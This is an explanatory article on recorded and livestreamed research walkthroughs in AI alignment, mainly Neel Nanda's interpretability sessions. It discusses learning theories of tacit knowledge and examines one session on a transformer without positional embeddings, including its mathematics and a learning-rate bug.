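# Recorded and livestreamed research walkthroughs in AI alignment

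## What a research walkthrough is and why researchers began making them

A research walkthrough is a recording or livestream in which a researcher works on a real problem or reads a paper while thinking aloud. The viewer sees the researcher write code, run it, get a puzzling result and decide what to do about it. Nearly all the public examples in AI alignment come from Neel Nanda, who posted his first in October 2022. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda has since come to lead an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. Nanda and the few others who make or recommend these recordings hope that beginners will pick up some of how an expert makes decisions, which is hard to learn from anything in print.

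### What a published paper leaves out

The biologist Peter Medawar, a Nobel laureate who directed Britain's National Institute for Medical Research, made the classic complaint about print in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964). (Some sources date the talk to 1963, probably because the 1964 airing was a repeat. The BBC's *Programme Index* (1964) lists a "second broadcast" on 4 January.) He argued that the paper is a fraud because its standard layout gives readers a false picture of the thinking behind the work, not because scientists fake data. In his account, the results section presents facts without explaining why anyone looked for them, and the author waits until the discussion to ask, with feigned innocence, whether they mean anything.

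Medawar blamed this layout on a theory of science that he traced mainly to John Stuart Mill. According to that theory, called induction, a scientist first collects observations without prejudice, and a general law then emerges from them. Medawar disagreed for three reasons. Nobody observes without prejudice, because what people notice depends on what they have noticed before. Finding an idea and testing it are separate acts, which Mill had treated as one. And a generalisation that contains more information than the observations it is based on cannot follow from them with certainty. In real work, he argued, a scientist starts with an expectation, often no better than a guess, and uses it to decide which observations count and which experiments are worth doing. If the author hides that expectation, readers can't see the reason for the rest of the paper.

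His remedy was to put the discussion first. That would tell readers what the scientist expected, but not which hypotheses the scientist abandoned in the first week. Machine-learning papers already tend to announce their main idea in the abstract, so this part of his complaint applies less to them, but they still leave out much of the work. Someone who knew research only from papers would not guess how much time researchers lose to broken tools and petty bottlenecks. leogao once blamed inexperience for those lost hours, but writes in *leogao's shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, that anyone who does novel work will always spend most of their time that way.

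Nanda has written about the same gap. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he acknowledges that research in a young field can feel "messy, confusing, and intimidating". In a later post in that series, *My research process*, he warns that newcomers often assume everything in a paper is reasonable or principled, when even great papers contain makeshift work and clear flaws.

### Judgment, tacit knowledge and thinking aloud

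The newcomer lacks research judgment, the ability to choose well what to try, what to doubt and when to stop, which researchers often call research taste. In *My research process*, Nanda uses the term for every project decision that has no obvious right answer. Choosing the problem is the best-known example, but he also includes deciding whether an odd result deserves a closer look and predicting which experiments will be conclusive. He divides the skill into intuition, explicit knowledge of the field, a sense of which problems matter, and the conviction to keep going through setbacks. He adds that conviction generally comes well before correct intuitions.

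Nanda believes that people mostly learn this skill, but slowly, because the feedback is slow. A researcher may find out within minutes or days whether a piece of code or an experiment was any good, but it can take months or years to find out whether a project was worth starting. He compares the beginner to a neural network with very little training data. A mentor helps by supplying answers early, and Nanda advises the student to predict the mentor's answer before hearing it and, if the prediction was wrong, to work out why.

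Much of what a mentor passes on is tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who formerly led research and development at Khan Academy, observes in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* that fields such as research and design rely on apprenticeship, and that people often struggle to learn the trade without it. Apprenticeship places are scarce. Wiblin says Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers, which is a lot for one person, but a video can reach far more people.

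The essayist Samo Burja defines tacit knowledge more strictly, as knowledge that "can't properly be transmitted via verbal or written instruction". His definition fits woodworking well but research walkthroughs rather badly, because much of what viewers get from a walkthrough is speech. The wider definition includes things a researcher could have written down but never thought worth writing, such as which plot they look at first.

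In a walkthrough, researchers think aloud, which means they say their thoughts while doing a task instead of explaining it afterwards. Researchers who explain a task afterwards know how it turned out and can tidy the account, intentionally or not, whereas those who talk while working don't yet know which remarks will look foolish.

### The research on the screen

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when the systems do something else. One obstacle is that even the creators of these systems do not fully understand what happens inside them (Northeastern University course page, 2026). In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and alter a neural network's internal activity to learn how it computes its outputs. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares this to turning a compiled program, which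 only a machine can read, back into source code that a person can follow.

The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can record the numbers at any stage, or change them and see how this affects the output.

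This sort of work suits recording because it happens almost entirely on a computer, and with a small model the researcher can make a guess and test it in one sitting. *Streaming science on Twitch*, a LessWrong post that proposed broadcasting the actual practice of science, suggested starting with machine learning and other computer-based sciences for this reason. Its author had noticed that a professional poker player's decisions on a livestream mixed gut feeling with technical calculation. The author thought early-career researchers without a mentor would gain most from watching scientists make decisions on a livestream. The post also predicted that much of the footage would be boring.

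### Formats and near neighbours

In an exploratory session, the researcher codes and runs experiments without knowing the answer in advance. In a paper read-along, the researcher comments on a published paper while reading it. Because the paper's findings are already fixed, a read-along shows how an expert takes in a claim and where they start to distrust it, but little about how to decide what to try next.

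A researcher can livestream either of these, or record the screen privately and post the file later. A live audience can ask why the researcher just did something. But after several streams, Matuschak suspects in *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?* that plain screen captures may be better, because someone who joins a five-hour session late has missed the explanation of its purpose. If a screen capture has no narration, the viewer sees the actions but has to guess the reasons.

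Recordings can also be used to train AI models. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests collecting alignment researchers' screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and running spoken commentary so that models could learn to imitate how they work. These recordings would look much like walkthroughs, but the researchers wouldn't need to choose an instructive problem or make their commentary intelligible to a beginner.

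Research walkthroughs differ from several similar, more familiar kinds of video. A lecturer presents what the field has already settled. The page for Northeastern's interpretability course, for example, links videos of many of the Tuesday lectures, on subjects such as steering a model or locating where it stores a fact, but none of the Thursday sessions in which student teams reported on their unfinished projects. A podcast guest talks about research after it is done. On AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on AI safety research, Nanda explained what he had found and how he understood it long after he had finished the work in his papers. The instructor in a polished tutorial may type code in front of the viewer, but has normally planned the steps beforehand and knows that they work.

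### From programmers' streams to alignment research

Programmers were broadcasting their work years before alignment researchers tried it. The best-known series is Handmade Hero, which began on 17 November 2014. In it, Casey Muratori set out to write a complete, professional-quality game from scratch and explain every line of its source code on camera. TIGSource, a site about independent games, reported at the time that viewers could watch live on Twitch every weekday evening and find the videos on YouTube afterwards. According to the series page at Handmade Network, there are an estimated 600 episodes or more, and Muratori kept sessions to an hour so that people coding along at home could keep up. Handmade Hero is partly a course, since Muratori promised to explain everything, but it showed that people would watch somebody program in real time, day after day.

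In alignment, the first step was a set of informal videos that interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic recorded in 2021 about their early attempts to reverse engineer transformers. They were intended for colleagues at other institutions. According to the notice on Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, viewers should treat them like talks on early results at a research group meeting, because the thinking is "very rough and errors are very possible". The videos were talks with no live experiments, so they were not yet walkthroughs, but as with later recordings, the researchers were willing to publish thoughts that might turn out wrong. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the group's polished paper, soon superseded the first few videos.

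Nanda had worked on this line of research with Chris Olah at Anthropic. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was independent and producing resources to help build the field. According to the dated index of his blog, he posted a stream-of-consciousness read-along of the same *Mathematical Framework* paper on 14 October 2022. The first exploratory session, in which he trained a tiny transformer to see whether it could infer the order of its tokens unaided, followed on 1 November. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, he called it an experiment in showing research "warts and all" and hoped viewers would learn how long things take, how often they go wrong and what being confused looks like.

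More read-alongs followed within weeks, including one with three of the paper's authors. In February 2023 he posted a recorded call in which he advised on someone's project, and in March he posted a walkthrough of replicating a paper.

On 31 March 2024, Parker Conley began collecting videos of skilled people at work, from blacksmiths to chief executives, in *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject* (Conley, 2024). Conley reasoned that tacit knowledge usually passes from master to apprentice, that masters are scarce, and that video could let more people learn from them. Burja had made a similar case in *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer*, where he argued that video can capture what experimental scientists "might not know that they know". Conley thought cooking and housekeeping had already benefited from video, but was unsure about research and mathematics. Conley asks contributors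 to say why the expert in a video is credible, but tells them not to let that rule stop them from contributing, because the collection needs quantity.

### How many there are

Very few alignment researchers seem to have publicly released recordings of themselves doing research, although a newcomer to the field, commenting on the forum version of *Real time research recording*, asked for other AI safety researchers to start. Nanda is the only alignment researcher in the research section of Conley's list, which also includes Matuschak and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who films himself thinking about mathematics problems. Bryce Meyer, the main maintainer of the interpretability software library TransformerLens, has run a weekly live coding session for a Slack group, but that is more software maintenance than research. No alignment researcher other than Nanda appears to have published a series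 of exploratory sessions in 2025 or 2026. In September 2025, Nanda was still sending beginners to his own recordings to show them what a tiny exploratory project looks like.

The practice may be spreading faster in the neighboring field of computer-checked mathematical proofs. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* shows several members planning or starting livestreams between September 2025 and January 2026.

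Few walkthroughs have been recorded, most of them by Nanda, so despite enthusiasm for the format there is little evidence that watching an expert make decisions improves the viewer's own. Nanda's *My research process* recommends acquiring taste by doing research, finding a mentor, reading papers critically and arguing with peers, but doesn't mention watching recordings of other researchers.

Walkthroughs can also be selective. Nanda said openly that he had picked a small, self-contained problem because it would record well, and that he would not have published the session if it had been too much of a mess. This is a milder filter than the one Medawar complained about. Another researcher might filter much more heavily without saying so, and it is unclear how a viewer could tell from the recording alone whether the process was genuine or staged.

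## Theories of how watching an expert could teach judgment

Psychologists, education researchers and sociologists were studying how people learn from watching experts long before anyone filmed alignment research. Their theories suggest what a viewer should and should not be able to learn from a research walkthrough.

### One method out of six

The closest theory is cognitive apprenticeship, which Collins, Brown and Newman set out in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1987 technical report that became a book chapter in 1989. They thought schools taught facts reasonably well but hid how experts use them. A pupil may read a lot of good prose without learning to write, because the page doesn't show how the writer planned it. Medawar had made much the same complaint about scientific papers.

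Their remedy came from a West African tailoring shop that the anthropologist Jean Lave had studied. Apprentices there watched a master at work, tried the job themselves with help, and got less help as they improved. This suits tailoring because an apprentice can see the master sew a seam, and can usually tell from the finished garment where their own seam went wrong. Reading, writing and mathematics happen mostly in the head, so Collins and colleagues wanted experts to say their thoughts aloud while they worked. A recorded walkthrough provides in full only the first of the six teaching methods they describe.

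| Method | What happens | In a recorded walkthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The expert does the task and voices the reasons for each step | Yes |
| Coaching | The expert watches the learner work and gives hints and feedback | No |
| Scaffolding | The expert takes on the parts the learner can't yet manage, then gradually withdraws | No, though shared code gives some fixed help |
| Articulation | The learner puts their own reasoning into words | Only if the viewer does it unprompted |
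| Reflection | The learner compares their own way of working with the expert's | The expert's half only |
| Exploration | The learner sets and solves problems alone | Only if the viewer goes off and does it |

Research walkthroughs match modelling very closely. Collins and colleagues illustrate modelling with a teacher who reads a text aloud in one voice and, in another, says what she thinks the author means and what might come next. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda did nearly the same for three hours, saying which parts of the paper he thought readers undervalued and which he thought were a waste of time.

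Modelling matters in this theory because it gives learners a picture of the whole task before they attempt it. Collins and colleagues think this picture leaves more attention free during the first attempts, makes the master's corrections easier to understand, and guides learners when they later practise alone. These benefits arrive only after the learner has started doing the work, so someone who watches walkthroughs but never runs an experiment would get none of them. A learner without a mentor would miss the second benefit, because they would have no corrections to understand.

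Collins and colleagues suggest recording both the expert and the student so that the student can compare the two. But they often prefer what they call an abstracted replay, which highlights the features that mattered most and leaves out the rest. An unedited recording of a research session keeps everything, so a beginner has to work out which parts are important.

The tailors also had more than one master, whereas nearly all the public recordings in alignment are Nanda's. Apprentices who see several experts learn that a job can be done in different ways and that nobody knows all of it. Viewers of these recordings therefore have little way to tell expert practice from Nanda's personal habits.

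It is hard to say how much modelling achieves by itself, because the successes that Collins and colleagues cite come from programmes that combined it with other methods. In one reading programme, reciprocal teaching, the teacher demonstrated skills such as summarising a paragraph, then coached pupils as they took turns as the teacher. Their comprehension scores rose considerably, but the coaching and practice may have contributed to the gain. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Active Live Coding in CS1* (2025), a study of an introductory programming course, Shah, Rexin and colleagues point out that modelling exposes learners to an expert's strategies but does not necessarily give them control over those strategies.

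### What the viewer has to do

The psychologist Albert Bandura holds in *Observational Learning* that people can learn by observation nearly everything they can learn from direct experience, with much less tedium and danger. But he says that observers have to attend to the right things, remember them, turn the memory into action, and want to act on it.

A beginner could fail at any of these. What people notice depends partly on what they already know, so a beginner may study the syntax of a plotting command and miss the moment when the researcher gives up on a hypothesis. Beginners remember rules they have built from what they saw, and their preconceptions can distort those rules. They seldom act on the rules well at first. They have to compare each attempt with what they had in mind and adjust, which is easier for someone who already has the component skills. Seeing an expert flounder might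 reassure one beginner and put another off trying, and Bandura's theory doesn't settle which is more likely.

Bandura also describes abstract observational learning, which is probably the best theoretical reason to think that people can learn judgment from video. Someone who sees people apply the same moral standard to several quite different conflicts can pick up the standard and apply it to a new one. Likewise, a viewer might watch a researcher distrust three unrelated results because a more mundane explanation would have produced the same plot, and start checking their own plots for such explanations. The viewer needs several cases that differ on the surface to extract a rule like that, because a single case could support many different rules.

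How much a viewer learns from these cases should depend on what they do while watching. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sort learners into four modes by their visible behaviour. Passive learners only pay attention. Active learners also do something with the material, such as underlining a sentence. Constructive learners produce something the material did not contain, such as an explanation or a prediction, and interactive learners do so in dialogue with a partner. Chi and Wylie predict more learning at each step from passive to interactive. They also expect the kind of learning to differ, with passive learners able to recall what they took in, active learners able to apply it, and constructive learners able to transfer it to new situations. Research judgment has to transfer to be useful, because the viewer will never face exactly the problem in the video.

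Chi and Wylie use video as one of their examples, so their categories are easy to apply to walkthroughs. A viewer who just plays the video from start to finish is passive. Pausing, rewinding and copying the researcher's code are active. A viewer who stops the video before an experiment runs and writes down what they expect to see is being constructive. Five people who watched Nanda's first exploratory session together reported pausing it to make predictions, which counts as constructive and, if they argued about the predictions, interactive. Chi and Wylie acknowledge that their method can miss a viewer who sits still but is thinking hard.

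The evidence for the ranking is good but not uniform. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in a university physics course, where students who spent a week making predictions, solving problems and discussing them scored significantly higher on that week's exam than students who attended ordinary lectures. But when Shah and colleagues added coding exercises and peer discussion to live coding for a whole term, they found no significant gain in learning. In a laboratory test of all four modes, 161 undergraduates learned about theories of decision-making from a text, and the passive group did best and the constructive group worst. The experimenters suspected that the extra tasks had overloaded the students. The same could easily happen to a newcomer who tries to predict an expert's next experiment while still working out what the last one measured. Such a viewer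 might do better to watch once to follow what happens and make predictions the second time.

### What a camera can catch

Some of what an expert knows may never get into a recording, though Samo Burja is optimistic about this. In *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* he argues that few people can invent a craft's techniques for themselves, but many can copy what they can watch closely. For most of history they had to be in the room to watch, so if a master woodworker's few apprentices failed to learn the craft, it was lost when the master died. Now that cameras are cheap and anyone can search for a video, Burja thinks learners can "partially replicate the master-apprentice relationship".

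His main example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who could not find a coach. Yego watched the Norwegian Olympic thrower Andreas Thorkildsen on YouTube, took detailed notes and tried to imitate the finer points of the movements. He got a coach only six months before the 2012 Olympics, more than ten years after taking up the sport, and became world champion in 2015.

Yego also practised what he saw in the videos, and he could measure the distance of every throw. A researcher who copies Nanda's way of choosing experiments has no comparable measurement. Yego is only one case, and Burja does not say how many other throwers studied the same videos without success.

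Burja limits his claim to tacit knowledge that is "visually apparent". A javelin throw qualifies, but his examples of tacit knowledge include assessing a startup, which nobody would learn from a film of an investor silently reading a business plan. Research judgment is more like the investor's skill than the thrower's. A walkthrough therefore depends on the researcher's narration to convey what the video can't show, and the researcher will leave some things out.

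In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (not the Allan Collins of *Cognitive Apprenticeship*) offers a better way to sort out what a recording can capture. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has put it into words, and stresses that skilled work usually involves all three.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. The expert may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs it, which Harry Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Much of everyday research practice seems to be of this kind, such as how long to spend on a bug before giving up. Recordings should be most useful for this kind of knowledge, because they can show a habit even if the researcher doesn't realise it is worth mentioning. They can't remove the mismatch completely, because someone watching later can't ask about a step the researcher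 skipped as obvious, as a student in the room could.

An earlier, more detailed classification by Collins (2001) supports the same conclusion. It includes ostensive knowledge, passed on by pointing or demonstrating, and unrecognised knowledge, which experts use without realising they have it. A researcher who circles part of a plot with the cursor and calls it weird is passing on ostensive knowledge. A recording may also preserve unrecognised knowledge, though beginners are not the most likely to notice it.

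Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. It matters a great deal in javelin throwing and in laboratory work with delicate equipment, but very little in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers do little physical work beyond typing.

Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest to record. It consists of judgments that depend on a community's standards, which change with context and have never been successfully written down as rules. Harry Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In research, the equivalents would be judging how much evidence makes a result convincing and which open questions are worth a year of work. A recording can show a researcher making such a judgment, but one judgment doesn't reveal the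 standard behind it, and the standard may later change. In the 2022 exploratory session, Nanda studied a toy transformer on an artificial task. By September 2025 he was telling newcomers that interpreting toy models of this sort was a past fad that he no longer recommended. Viewers can still learn from the recording how he deals with a training run that goes wrong, but the idea it gives them of what to train is dated.

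One of Harry Collins's case studies suggests how much personal contact can matter. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how long a small cylinder of the crystal keeps ringing. The hard part is holding the crystal without absorbing its energy. Western laboratories failed to match the Russian figures for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, the group in Glasgow succeeded only after a Russian scientist spent time in its laboratory. The case shows that written papers were not enough, but it doesn't show that a video would have failed. Some of the missing skill was also manual, so the case may exaggerate the problem for research done on a computer.

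Some philosophers doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) objects that Harry Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, not that a group has knowledge of its own. The dispute makes little practical difference for walkthroughs, because even if Turner is right, learners still need interaction, which a recording doesn't offer.

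### Counting the decisions

Nanda extends his comparison of the beginner to a barely trained neural network. He likens doing research to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from how they eventually turn out. A mentor provides something closer to supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. Papers are a fixed set of examples that someone else collected, and the set is biased because failed projects are rarely published.

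Nanda doesn't say where recordings belong in this scheme, but they seem to fall between mentors and papers. Like a mentor, a recording shows an expert's answer to a specific question, often followed within minutes by the result. If the viewer commits to an answer first, each decision becomes a labeled training example. But the questions all come from the expert's project, and a competent researcher avoids many of the problems beginners run into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them.

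A walkthrough is likely to show many decisions about what to look at next but few about which problem to work on. Nanda advises people exploring a small model to make a new plot every few minutes. At one plot every four minutes, seven hours of video would show 105 plots, and the researcher decides what to look at next after each one. Decisions to change course are much rarer. Nanda recommends switching approach after two hours without learning anything, which could happen at most three times in seven hours. If the video covers one or two projects, the viewer sees one or two choices of problem and would have to watch about 370 to 735 hours to see 105 of them.

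These figures are illustrative, and 105 is probably too high. A researcher who is stuck on a bug makes no plots, and Nanda spent about 15 minutes of his first session on sudden jumps in the training error. Some plots also involve little decision-making. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview from 2023, he describes exploring by plotting things in a fairly undirected way. Plots of the same small model are also not independent examples, so they may teach a viewer a lot about that model but less about how to investigate the next one.

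The figure for choices of problem is also on the high side. Nanda chose the question for his first session before he started recording, and he considered whether it would record well, which a researcher deciding what to spend six months on would not do. So the recordings may well show no real choices of problem.

Differences in how quickly feedback arrives widen the gap. A plot appears within seconds, so the viewer can see whether the researcher's guess was right, but not whether a different experiment would have been more useful. Nanda estimates that feedback on that kind of choice takes weeks. It may take months to learn whether the project was worth doing.

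If these theories are right, people who watch exploratory sessions should get better at the decisions they see often and whose outcomes they also see: how fast to work, what to plot first, when to state a guess before testing it, and when to suspect a bug. They should improve much less at choosing problems. Viewers should gain more if they make predictions, explain the steps to someone or rerun the code with changes, provided they already know enough to follow the session. If people who only watched chose better projects afterwards, most of the reasoning in these theories would need revising.

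## An exploratory session followed decision by decision

Nanda's first exploratory session, from November 2022, is good to follow closely because he published the code and a viewer who reran it found a bug. The tiny transformer he trained learned to infer the order of its tokens unaided, with two layers. Most of his decisions were small, and they are easier to judge with some of the mathematics alongside.

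### Turning the question into a task

Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, doesn't account for their order by itself. For each token, the model computes a query (what information would be useful here), a key (what information this token offers) and a value (the information itself). It compares a token's query with each available key separately and takes most from the tokens whose keys match best. As Nanda explained to The Inside View, nothing in this procedure indicates that tokens 15 and 16 are next to each other. Designers usually add a positional embedding, a list of numbers specific to each position, to the numbers that represent the token, but Nanda left these embeddings out.

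"Can the model recover position?" is too vague to test, so Nanda chose a specific task that requires knowing the order of the tokens. At every token, the model has to output the token before it. Given "cup, hat, fox", the right output at "fox" is "hat". This task is convenient because the researcher always knows the right answer and can generate as many examples as the model needs. If the tokens are random, the model can't use grammar to guess the answer, so a very low loss (the measure of how wrong its predictions are) means it has found the order.

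Real language models also perform a similar task. If a text has already mentioned "Neel Nanda" several times, a model that reaches "Neel" again should predict "Nanda". To do this, it first has to mark the earlier "Nanda" as the token that followed "Neel", which means moving information forward one place. Attention heads that complete repeated phrases like this are called induction heads. Nanda told The Inside View that they occur in basically every model anyone has checked, up to 70 billion parameters.

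One layer is too few for the previous-token task. If Nanda had instead asked the model to output each token's position number, one layer could have been enough, and he could have reached a different conclusion.

### Why the model needs two layers

Nanda reports that a two-layer model solves the task. A short argument shows that a one-layer model can't, however wide it is.

Without positional embeddings, a token's key in the first layer depends only on which token it is. Suppose the model receives A, B, C and then, separately, B, A, C. At C it has the same three tokens available in both cases, so it gives them the same weights and gets the same sum. The rest of its computation at C uses only that sum and C itself, so it must give the same output both times, although the right answer is B in the first case and A in the second. At best it is right half the time. By the tenth token there are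 nine candidates, and if they are all different and in random order, the best possible guess is right one time in nine.

A second layer helps because the first layer's outputs do depend on position. The reason is the causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Designers include it so that a model learning to predict the next word can't simply read that word. Suppose the first layer spreads its attention evenly over everything the mask allows. At the nth token, its output is then the average of the first n tokens:

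(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) uses the same running average as part of a mathematical construction. The first token makes up all of the average at position one, half at position two, a third at position three, and so on. If the model can recognise the first token's contribution, for example because every sequence starts with the same special token, the size of that contribution gives the position.

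The layer's other step, a small network called the MLP, can turn the fraction 1/n into whatever numbers the second layer needs. One solution would be for the MLP to compute each token's position m and also m². In the second layer, the nth token could then score every earlier token, and itself, as

2(n − 1)m − m²

which is highest when m = n − 1. At the fifth token, the scores for tokens one to five are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15, so the fourth token wins. If the model multiplies all the scores by a large enough constant, nearly all the attention goes to the fourth token, and the model can copy it to the output.

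This shows that two layers are enough in principle, though training may find a different solution. It also suggests that the problem is easier for a toy model with short sequences, because the first token's share drops by 0.5 between the first and second positions, by about 0.009 between the tenth and eleventh, and by only about 0.0001 between the hundredth and the hundred-and-first.

### Fifteen minutes on loss spikes

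Nanda had to train a model before he could look inside it, and the loss kept jumping upwards. He spent about 15 minutes of the session on this.

The cause was probably a one-word mistake in the code that set the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each training step. Researchers often start with a low rate and raise it over the first hundred steps or so, because early updates can be erratic. To raise the rate over 100 steps and then hold it constant, the code should multiply it by the smaller of 1 and step/100. A viewer called MadHatter noticed that Nanda's code used the larger.

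| Training step | Multiplier with min, as intended | Multiplier with max, as written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With max, the warm-up never happens, and after step 100 the learning rate rises until training ends. As MadHatter pointed out, this explains why training went well for a while and then went wrong. MadHatter changed max to min, reran the notebook and got a much smoother curve. That is good evidence for the diagnosis, since nothing else had changed.

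The error was still in the notebook that Nanda published, so he seems to have got past the spikes without finding what caused them. This did little harm, because he wanted to know whether a model could learn the task, and his did. If he had been comparing how quickly different models learn, the bug could have ruined the results.

It is less clear what a viewer should learn from those 15 minutes. They show how an expert behaves when training goes wrong, but someone who only watched could easily and wrongly conclude that this task makes training unstable. MadHatter found the cause by working with the code. The timing was also a clue, because when a run is stable at first and then gets steadily worse, that is a reason to check anything that changes with the number of steps. A plot of the learning rate would have shown the problem at once. A viewer who knows the ending can learn that check from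 the recording, even though Nanda apparently didn't use it.

### What the plots showed

Once the model was trained, Nanda had to decide what to plot. MadHatter's comments give some idea of what was on screen by the end. The output of MLP0 (the MLP in the first layer) looked like fairly clean positional embeddings. In the second layer, some of the attention went from a token to itself.

These were sensible places to look. If the second layer has learned to find the previous token, a grid of its attention weights should show a bright stripe one place off the diagonal. If MLP0 has computed positions, its output at the tenth token should be much the same whatever tokens the sequence contains.

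Clean positional embeddings from MLP0 are expected if the first layer averages the tokens and the MLP converts the average into a position. But they don't show how the MLP does this. It might use the first token's share of the average, but there are other possibilities. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a mechanism that relies on nearby tokens having more similar internal representations than distant ones.

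Running averages illustrate how such a resemblance can arise. The average of the first nine tokens and the average of the first ten share nine tokens. If all the tokens are different and their embeddings are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, with m the smaller, is √(m/n), which is about 0.95 for positions nine and ten but only 0.32 for positions one and ten. The model could use this similarity to find near neighbours without recognising the first token. It would have to avoid choosing the current token, though, because every average is most similar to itself.

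That might account for the self-attention in the second layer. MadHatter suggested instead that the model was erasing information about the current token, which it doesn't need to output. There is little evidence for either explanation.

One experiment could help distinguish the two mechanisms. If every sequence starts with the same special token, the researcher can put a second copy of it in tenth place. The special token then makes up 2/10 of the average at position ten, the same as its 1/5 share at position five. A model that computes position from this share should behave as if it were at the fifth token and output the fourth, when the right answer is the ninth. A model that relies on similarity should still pick the ninth, because the average at position nine is still the closest to the one at position ten.

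The session ended without this kind of test. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* list the notebook among the library's demonstrations and describe it as a start on the analysis. When Nanda posted the video, he asked whether a second half would be worth recording. Nobody seems to have published a full account of how this model did it.

### The paper he hadn't seen

Seven months before the session, Haviv, Ram and colleagues had answered much the same question for ordinary language models in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). They trained models without positional embeddings and compared them with models that used one of three standard ways of supplying position: a learned vector for each position, fixed vectors made from sine and cosine waves, or ALiBi, which penalises attention between distant tokens. The table gives each model's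 perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The language models had 1.3 billion parameters. A masked model fills in hidden words and has no causal mask, so every token can attend in both directions.

| Source of position information | Language model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

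The causal language model without positional embeddings did almost as well as the one with learned vectors, though the gap was a little wider in models a tenth of the size. The masked language model without positional embeddings failed completely. This fits the argument about running averages, because a masked language model has no causal mask. Every token can attend to the same set of tokens, so an even spread of attention gives the same average at every position.

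Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model contained position information by training a probe, a separate small network, to predict each token's position from the numbers inside each layer. In the first layer the probe did no better than chance, but the model had acquired position information within four layers. By the middle layers the probe was about as accurate as on the model with learned vectors. When they shuffled the text before a token, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model was clearly using the order.

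They conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. Their evidence supports the role of the mask but doesn't settle how the model counts. The probe became less accurate further into the text, as expected if the signal is a share that shrinks like 1/n. But neighbouring running averages also become harder to tell apart as n grows, so the similarity mechanism would produce the same decline.

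A toy model can help here because a researcher can inspect all of it, but it may still mislead. Nanda's model apparently computed clean positions by the end of its first layer, whereas the larger model took several layers, so the two may work differently. Nanda complained to The Inside View about people who form elegant theories from toy models and never check them on real ones.

Nanda told a commenter that he hadn't seen the paper until someone pointed it out on Twitter. That hardly matters for an exercise like this, and he advises beginners not to worry about novelty in projects of a few days. But he warns that in more ambitious projects, people in this field often repeat existing work. Viewers won't learn how to avoid that from this session, because checking the literature is part of choosing a problem, which happened off camera.

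### Three ways of working

In the interview with The Inside View, Nanda described three modes of research. When he has a guess about what a model is doing, he works out what else should be true if he is right and tries to confirm it. When this goes suspiciously well, he worries about wishful thinking and tries to disprove his hypothesis. When a system confuses him, he tries to gain what he calls surface area by plotting things and following up whatever makes him curious. In a comment under the session, he explained that surface area means having a mental list of confusing phenomena, somewhat useful ideas and things to investigate next.

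The session has clear examples of two of these. Training the model on the previous-token task directly tested whether it could learn the task. Once it had, Nanda was exploring a system he didn't yet understand. The session shows much less of him trying to disprove an explanation, since he stopped before he had a complete one. Someone who learned research only from this session would see how an expert arrives at a plausible explanation but not how he tries to disprove it, which Nanda thinks is an essential skill. He warns beginners that being really convinced of a hypothesis is very different from its being true.

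He seems at first to contradict himself about exploration. In the interview he called it his most productive mode and the source of his biggest insights, but in an earlier comment under the session he told a viewer that working through a standard set of tools without a real hypothesis was valid but harder than making and testing guesses. The interviewer pressed him on a similar tension, that he recommends both having hypotheses and being willing to be surprised.

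Nanda answered that a hypothesis gives you somewhere to start, and that it is hard to notice what is surprising if you have no idea what is going on. He has seen enough models to notice when a plot looks odd, so exploration might work better for him than for a beginner. He suggests setting a timer for five minutes and trying to think of several explanations, while expecting all of them to be wrong. A viewer could do this by pausing the session before Nanda looks inside the trained model. The two mechanisms above would be good explanations to compare, because they predict different results when the first token appears again later in the sequence.

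### How fast to move

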